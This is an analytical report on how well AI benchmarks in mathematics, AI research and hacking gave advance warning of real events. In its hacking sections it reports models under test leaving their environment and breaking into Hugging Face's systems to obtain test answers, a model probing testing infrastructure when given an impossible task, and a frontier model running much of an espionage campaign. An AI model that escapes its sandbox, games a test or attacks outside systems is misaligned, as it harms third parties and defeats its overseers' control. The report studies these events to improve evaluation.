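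Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, measure real effects more directly than benchmarks do. But they take months, as a recent biology trial did, so a company may have released a newer model before the results are ready. METR's second developer trial also had problems because participants refused to work without AI. Surveys of experts are faster, but outside experts may lack crucial information, and the public has good reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff.

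Outside assessors with access to a company's internal data could address both of these objections to surveys. METR did this kind of work at Anthropic, in an early example, and produced an estimate of research speed that no public benchmark could have provided. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions, so readers can learn what METR believes but can check only part of its reasoning. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published more detailed data.

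Chan's more basic objection was that the search for substitutes assumes an accurate test would still be reassuring. Once AI systems become dangerous, an accurate test will show that they are. Developers can use better tests to learn when this has happened, but those tests will not give them the low scores that once justified a release.

### The dates

RE-Bench has a maximum score of 1.82, so its 20% mark is 0.36 and its 90% mark is 1.64. The best models were already above 0.36 within weeks of its release, so the signal date depends more on when METR published the benchmark than on when the ability appeared. The criterion event is the acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to AI. The date used here is that of METR's assessment, October 2026, but the acceleration may have happened earlier, which would shorten the lead times.

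| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | November 2024 | By December 2024 | Not by the end of 2025 | AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, by October 2026 | At most 23 months |
| MLE-bench | October 2024 | After October 2024 | Unknown | AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, by October 2026 | Less than 24 months |
| PaperBench | April 2025 | April 2025 | Unknown | AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, by October 2026 | At most 18 months |
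| InnovationEval | October 2026 | Not yet, for models that had not seen the answer | Not yet | AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, by October 2026 | None; no signal before the event |

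## Mathematics tests and the new proofs of 2026

Mathematical results have definite dates, whereas it is hard to say exactly when AI began to speed up research at Anthropic. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, and one proof or counterexample settles it. In 2026, AI settled several famous conjectures, after models had improved for five years on increasingly hard mathematics tests.

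### Four famous problems

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In the best known arrangements, which came from square grids, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum grows as n^(1+ε), with ε shrinking to zero as *n* increases. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed however large *n* becomes. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and came across the proof while testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

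The Jacobian conjecture was disproved two months later. It held that if a polynomial function from a space to itself is reversible near every point, it must be reversible as a whole, so no two points can end up in the same place. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to it, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). The counterexample sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (on the blog What's new, 2026) that anyone can check this quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The conjecture is also false in all higher dimensions, but remains open in two.

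In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991. It states roughly that waves can focus to extreme intensity only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its computer-checked version to the next day.

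The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. That would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

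The May result is the natural event to measure lead times against because, according to OpenAI, it was the first time an AI had solved a prominent open problem, central to its field, on its own. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first autonomous AI result that was "exciting in itself" and not just as a leading indicator. Choosing the Riemann hypothesis instead would add six months to every lead time below.

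### From school problems to the Olympiad

OpenAI researchers published GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren, in October 2021. A problem might ask how many rolls a baker started with if three trays of 12 are gone and five rolls remain. GPT-3 solved about 55% when a second model chose the best of many attempts, so scores were already past the 20% mark on release. GPT-4 saturated the benchmark in March 2023 with a score of 92%.

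Academic researchers published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, in March 2021. Such a problem might ask how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 (the answer is 400). The best model at release solved 6.9%. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in September 2024.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students, with 15 questions in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 questions. OpenAI reported 74% for o1 in September 2024 and 96.7% for o3 that December. The AIME went from its signal date to saturation in three months.

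At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write full proofs for six problems, and human graders award up to seven points for each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. But Google DeepMind had built both systems specifically for mathematics, people translated the problems into a formal language, and one problem took the systems three days. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points (83%) within the contest's time limit, enough for a gold medal but below the 90% mark.

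Both of the 2025 models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the result revealed little, because the first five had been fairly easy by the contest's standards and the sixth very hard. The Olympiad did not show whether a model could find an unusual idea when standard techniques were not enough.

### FrontierMath and the jump to 25%

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test that would not saturate as quickly as earlier ones. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original, unpublished problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for an advanced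 graduate student. Epoch added a fourth tier of research-level problems in mid-2025.

When the benchmark launched, no model solved more than 2% of its problems. Six weeks later, on 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2%. The jump was less dramatic than it looked. Epoch had mostly advertised the benchmark with its hardest problems, but about a quarter of all the problems were in the easiest tier, so a model could have scored 25% without solving any that would occupy a researcher.

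The announcement also started a dispute, because Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In January 2025 Epoch apologised for not being more open and said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership earlier. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

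The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed in the meantime, so the difference between the scores does not prove that OpenAI cheated. The signal dates from December 2024 by OpenAI's figure, but from around July 2025 by Epoch's own tests.

Later results make it unlikely that access to the problems explains the progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, including 10 of the 20 hidden problems but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model would probably have done better on those than on the hidden ones.

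Faulty problems distorted the scores more than access did. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including 19 of the original 50 on Tier 4, by the count on systems-analysis.ru. If no model could get credit for those 19, the highest possible score was 62%, and the 20% mark scaled to that maximum is about 12.4%. GPT-5 Pro narrowly passed that in October 2025 by solving six of the 48 problems (12.5%). Allowing for the faults therefore moves Tier 4's signal date from January 2026 to October 2025.

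In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4 (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), or all but one of its roughly 40 problems. Nine days later, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that the model had solved the last problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

### What a high score was supposed to mean

Before the launch in 2024, Epoch showed sample problems to several winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". Tim Gowers thought that solving even one was well beyond the AI of the time. Richard Borcherds said that finding a numerical answer is not quite the same as coming up with an original proof. Epoch conceded in its paper that a test with automatically checkable answers leaves out proof-writing and open-ended exploration.

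Progress was faster than Tao and Gowers expected. Models saturated Tier 4, which was harder than anything in the original set, 22 months after the first problems came out. Borcherds's distinction was sound, but it wrongly suggested that original proofs would come after high scores, perhaps long after. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture more than three months before any model was known to have saturated Tier 4. A model can find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 80 years and still fail on problems that specialists solve in a few days.

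Part of this delay may come from secrecy. The May proof came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI may have known from its internal scores that the model was unusually strong.

### How much notice the tests gave

The lead time to May 2026 was 55 months for GSM8K, 47 for MATH and 20 for the AIME. It was 10 months for the Olympiad, or 22 if the specialised systems of 2024 count. For FrontierMath, it was 10 to 17 months for the first three tiers and 4 to 7 for Tier 4. By these figures, most of the tests gave between one and several years' notice, but the hardest gave less than a year.

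But a long lead was not necessarily useful. Someone who saw MATH scores pass 20% in 2022 could not tell whether famous proofs were four or forty years away. Under the 24-month limit that Kaminsky and colleagues used for currency crises, GSM8K and MATH would count as false alarms, and the AIME, the Olympiad and FrontierMath as hits. That limit is arbitrary, and a 48-month limit would make MATH a hit. Still, the 24-month limit does show that the easy tests were too far from research for their scores to suggest a date.

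The order in which models passed the tests was more informative than any single score. Almost three years separated the signal dates of GSM8K and the AIME. In the next 16 months, models passed 20% on all the harder tests up to Tier 4. By January 2026 an observer could see that tests meant to last for years were lasting months, and that the next step up was unsolved research problems. Dates alone could not have given this warning, because AI had not yet produced any famous proofs from which to extrapolate. In this respect the mathematics tests added more than METR's time horizons, whose forecasts were based on a regular trend but did not point to an equally clear event.

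Still, few people seem to have drawn that conclusion. On 4 March 2026, eleven weeks before the unit distance result, Tao discussed AI with Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. According to OpenAI's summary, they expected AI to help with the "long tail" of lesser problems, while frontier research still depended on human judgement and creativity.

### Known techniques and new ideas

The opposite view is that problems with known answers reveal little about the ability to find new ideas. Whoever writes a test problem has already found a solution of manageable length, but a researcher does not know whether one exists. On this view, the scores rose before the proofs by coincidence, or because both reflect the general progress of AI.

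Researchers disagreed about how new the ideas in the unit distance proof were. The proof applied established methods from algebraic number theory to a geometric question, where hardly anyone had expected them to matter. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto suggested that AI's advantage was that it could try known methods for longer, and in more difficult territory, than people can without feeling overwhelmed. But the number theorist Arul Shankar thought the model had come up with "original ingenious ideas" and then carried them out.

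If Bubeck and Tsimerman are right, the tests measured much of what the proof required, because FrontierMath problems also reward broad knowledge and long, accurate calculations. The tests would then have been a good guide to this result but a poor one to mathematics that needs a new theory. Some evidence from later in the year fits this. AI-assisted searches broke the record for elliptic curves of high rank, a measure of how many independent families of fractional solutions an equation has. But all the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies devised in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one of the searchers as seeing "not even a hint" of a general method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

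The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge worked on it with Claude repeatedly for months, and that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One number theorist found that the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematicians have certified that it is correct but do not yet understand it well enough to say which of its ideas are new, or how many of them were Alpöge's. No test with a fixed answer key resembles this kind of project.

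The objection explains why the scores could not be used to predict when the proofs would come, but the scores were still relevant. The first famous result came from a general-purpose reasoning model, the same kind that had improved on every test since the AIME.

### Unsolved problems as tests

The obvious remedy is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. Such a test does not saturate in the usual way, because testers can replace each solved problem with another from an almost unlimited supply.

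However, testing a model on a single unsolved problem gives no warning that a solution is near. Suppose a model's chance of proving a conjecture in one attempt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. That is a thousandfold improvement, but a hundred attempts would still all fail about 90% of the time. If the chance then rises to one in fifty, a hundred attempts would produce at least one proof 87% of the time. Testers would see only failures until the first proof, which is the most extreme form of the floor effect.

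Partial results on the Riemann hypothesis gave better warning of its proof than Claude's failed attempt did. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related bound. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved" than a week before. That was a reasonable view of the mathematics, but the hypothesis was proved just over three months later. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the statement, had come in October, and human experts had already worked through it when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved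 the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared.

A collection of problems of varying difficulty can give earlier warning, because the easier ones are solved first. By May 2025 mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight (Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026)). They published these results in November 2025, six months before the unit distance result. In January 2026 Epoch released FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. In March GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the less important ones, about networks whose links can join more than two points.

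First Proof is a compromise between the two kinds of test. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not published, so a solution exists but no model can have seen it. In February 2026, OpenAI thought about five of its model's proofs for the first ten problems were probably correct. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model solved six or seven of the second ten in June. In October the best system solved nine of the third ten, according to First Proof (2026). That system, ProofCouncil, ran GPT-6 Astra many times at a cost of $1,888. The same model tested directly solved seven at a cost of $36. A difference of one or two may be luck, since each round has only ten problems. The October problems also had known solutions of at most 12 pages, so they were very different from an open problem such as the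 Riemann hypothesis.

Announcements of solved problems are a poor substitute for such tests, because companies rarely reveal how many problems their models failed to solve. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. That would be a success rate of 38% if it had tried 1,000 problems, but less than 4% if it had tried 10,000. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, therefore tested five AI systems on a fixed set of 68 of Erdős's unsolved problems, with the same budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

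That low score is evidence against the impression that AI can now solve almost any problem, but it mainly shows what AI can achieve on hard problems with a few hundred dollars of unsupervised work. It is not an upper limit, since months of work with an expert mathematician produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same season. A rise to 20% would signal that AI can settle respected conjectures cheaply and on demand, which none of the proofs of 2026 established.

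### The dates

All lead times run to the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

| Benchmark | Release | Signal date | Saturation date | Criterion event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | October 2021 | October 2021 | March 2023 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 55 months |
| MATH | March 2021 | June 2022 | September 2024 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 47 months |
| AIME | 2024 questions | September 2024 | December 2024 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 20 months |
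| Mathematical Olympiad | Annual contest | July 2025 (July 2024 for specialised systems) | Not by July 2025 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 10 months (22) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | December 2024 to July 2025 | Unknown | Unit distance, May 2026 | 10 to 17 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2025 | October 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
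| First Proof | February 2026 | February 2026 | October 2026 | Unit distance, May 2026 | 3 months |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | January 2026 | Unknown; first solution in March 2026 | Unknown | Unit distance, May 2026 | Undefined |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Late 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | Unit distance, May 2026 | None; released after the event |

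## Hacking tests and the attacks of 2026

Early warning matters more for hacking than for mathematics, because defenders need time to repair their software before attackers can use AI to break into it. Four events provide a check on the scores: an espionage campaign that AI largely carried out, a surge in recorded software flaws, an intrusion by models under test, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks. All four happened or came to light between November 2025 and November 2026.

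### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

The simplest tests come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams look for a weakness in a program or website and use it to retrieve secret text, the flag. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, collects 40 such puzzles from four professional competitions. In one, a website's code accidentally contains a user's password, and the site's extra login check has a fault. For each puzzle, the model gets the files and a command line, and scores only if it retrieves the flag. The fastest human team's time, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, shows how hard each puzzle is.

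Other benchmarks use flaws already found in real software. CyberGym contains 1,507 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The model reads a description of the flaw and has to write an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the repaired version of the program does not crash on the same input. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and requires much more, since the model must take control of the program by using the flaw to run code of its own choice.

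ExploitGym's makers estimate that 60% to 70% of its flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the highest attainable score, which puts the 20% mark at 13%. Epoch AI caps CyberGym at 95% because some of the descriptions are too vague.

Puzzles and single flaws do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, originally adapted public puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute then moved to cyber ranges because puzzles are too simple and leave out the monitoring that a real attacker would face. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step attack.

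### Cybench from 17.5% to 100%

Cybench came out in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 of the 40 puzzles (17.5%) without help. No model working alone solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

The benchmark also divided each puzzle into steps and gave partial credit. On that measure o1-preview scored 46.8%, although it retrieved only 10% of the flags unaided. With partial credit, scores would have passed the 20% mark from the start, so the signal date is later partly because scoring was all-or-nothing.

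A model had to solve nine puzzles to pass 20%, which probably happened in the first half of 2025. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, passed 17% and that successive Opus 4 models then scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s. The table adds Anthropic's own results for its later models, including their scores on CyberGym.

| Model | Release | Cybench | CyberGym |
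|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 83% |

Anthropic uses only 35 of the 40 Cybench puzzles, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the first score. It reports 100% for Opus 4.6 as the average success rate over 30 attempts at each puzzle, which means the model solved every puzzle every time. Saturation therefore came in February 2026, ten months earlier than Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. AI World misreads the 100% as at least one success in 30 attempts at each puzzle, which would delay saturation until April.

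Some of the rise may come from memorisation. Zhang and colleagues chose recent puzzles so that the first models tested would not have seen them, and found that nearly all the puzzles those models solved were newer than their training data. But the competition organisers have published detailed solutions, and later models could have learned from them.

### How fast the cyber time horizon grew

AISI also calculates a time horizon for hacking, much as METR does for software, but at 80% success. It uses short, self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. Human experts have timed themselves on just over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimates how long the others would take them.

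AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The later estimate covers the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Leaving out any one model changes it only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's software tasks.

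Two models then beat both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. By April 2026, that horizon would have grown to 29 minutes if it had doubled every 8 months, or 45 minutes if it had doubled every 4.7 months. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking, so a projection for the leading model would be somewhat higher. But in AISI's tests, Mythos Preview, announced in April, succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of them.

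Those six tasks are also the main weakness of the estimate. The longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. As with METR's suite, the best models failed too few long tasks for a precise estimate. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the horizon measurable. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what a determined user could get out of the new ones. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth long task on every attempt, and success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. AISI allows 100 million tokens in its ranges and finds that models would probably still improve with more. The capped horizon is therefore useful for measuring the pace of progress, but not for ruling out an attack.

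The February estimate was also internal. The public learned of it only after AISI had tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had both already overtaken it.

### Epoch's cyber index

On the older benchmarks, Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5, and some sceptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI says the confusion arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

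Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single cyber index, using a variant of the method behind its general index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If that trend had continued, the best model would have reached the same level around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

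Most of the jump came from harder tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which were weeks old. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for 16 stages on the way to full control. Anthropic found that all the tested models could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 got further. An experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser gave similar results. Anthropic reported that in several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (a way to make use of a flaw) only twice, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

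Nobody could have extrapolated from two successes to 181, which is another example of the floor effect. Scores on CyScenarioBench, the security firm Irregular's test of complete attacks, followed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on it when Opus 4.5 had almost saturated Cybench. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, 36.7%.

The index mostly measures the ability to exploit known flaws. Discovering flaws in source code is at least as important to defenders, but Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it, so the evidence for a jump in that ability is less direct.

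### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

No model had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, before April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

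These networks were easy targets because AISI had planted weaknesses in them, nobody was defending them, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

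| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model that succeeds in all twelve runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78% (one-sided 95% limit), so the two models may not be equally reliable. The fall in time and cost is clearer. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

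The first published scores on Zero Energy were already 100%, so it gave no warning before it saturated. If AISI had released it a few months earlier, it might have given some warning, but only by one model generation, since the score would have gone from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

The result also needs some discounting because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for avoiding detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have therefore become much better at breaking in but not much better at staying hidden, and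 tests on undefended networks reflect only the improvement in breaking in.

Scores also fall when the tests use newer flaws. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, about 65% of the attainable maximum.

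### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used AI to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes it as the first publicly known state-backed campaign in which a frontier model ran most of the operation.

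Cybench scores provided some warning of this. If the best score passed 20% in the first half of 2025, that was 5 to 10 months before Anthropic's report. The attacks must have happened before the report, so the actual warning time was shorter.

The ranges would have misled anyone who used them to rule out such a campaign. Opus 4.5, released the same month, stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and the attackers must have used an older model. A model that could not finish a simulated attack alone still did most of the work in real ones, presumably because people could help it past the difficult steps. A low score for unsupervised attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe in the hands of skilled attackers.

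### The surge in recorded flaws

Epoch AI counted the serious security flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in a standard public catalogue. The monthly count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase began when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

Some of those organisations were impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as an elite security researcher, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of its security testing in less than three weeks.

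The surge does not prove that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding flaws, because spending rose at the same time. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. The search for flaws is easy to divide among many copies of a model, so spending more can uncover more flaws even if the model is no better. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's abilities.

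The best counter-evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its code is among the most thoroughly checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Curl is an unusual case because earlier scanners may have left almost nothing to find. A model could be far better than its predecessors and still find only one flaw if only one remained. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same budget on code that no AI has checked before. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its clearest advantages were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save defenders time.

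The surge is still a real change, whatever caused it. By November 2025, five months before the surge, Opus 4.5 could already trigger crashes for more than half of the flaws in CyberGym. But CyberGym gives the model a description of each flaw, so its scores do not measure how well a model finds flaws on its own, and no score could have predicted how much Anthropic would spend.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

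On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability, and it described the incident as unprecedented. Hugging Face's own security team had detected and stopped the activity.

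The test was ExploitGym. According to Willison, the paper describing it appeared on 11 May, so the benchmark was about two months old when its use led to the kind of event it was supposed to warn of.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should have surprised nobody. Several independent tests had shown that frontier models could find and exploit flaws in real software. In AISI's ranges, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol consistently took over a simulated company network. In a test by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and in mobile devices. Both models also scored far above the earlier trend on the cyber index.

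This argument came a day after OpenAI's statement, so hindsight may have made the evidence look more conclusive than it had been, although the scores were older. On 11 June, five weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, Epoch had written that the abilities of the Mythos models were not just hype, and that wide access to them would require defenders to repair flaws much faster. Epoch had not predicted an accident, but it had described the ability behind one.

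Scores could not show that a model would attack a real company when nobody had asked it to. In a hacking test, the instructions tell the model to attack, so the score measures how often it succeeds when it tries. The expected number of unrequested intrusions depends on two further quantities:

expected intrusions = number of runs × chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds

Suppose a company makes 5,000 test runs, the model tries to break out in one run in 10,000, and 5% of its attempts succeed. The expected number of intrusions is 0.025. If a better model succeeds 60% of the time, the expected number rises to 0.3, which means about a one in four chance of at least one intrusion. If that model also tries in one run in 100, the expected number is 30. A perfect benchmark would measure the rise in the success rate from 5% to 60%, but not the hundredfold rise in how often the model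 tries.

The one earlier sign of such behaviour came from a mistake in a test, not from a benchmark designed to look for it. Epoch AI mentions that AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to get into the testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. This incident was more relevant to the July event than any score.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. In most of the summer's cases the models got in by basic means, although the Hugging Face intrusion took advanced skill. A benchmark of advanced hacking would not have helped predict the simpler cases.

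### The rise in attacks and the open-weight lag

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. In September software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Experts had still not seen more attackers exploiting flaws, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

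Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase therefore probably began about two months before officials recognised it. Anyone who checked the warning against the public record at the start of November would have judged it wrong.

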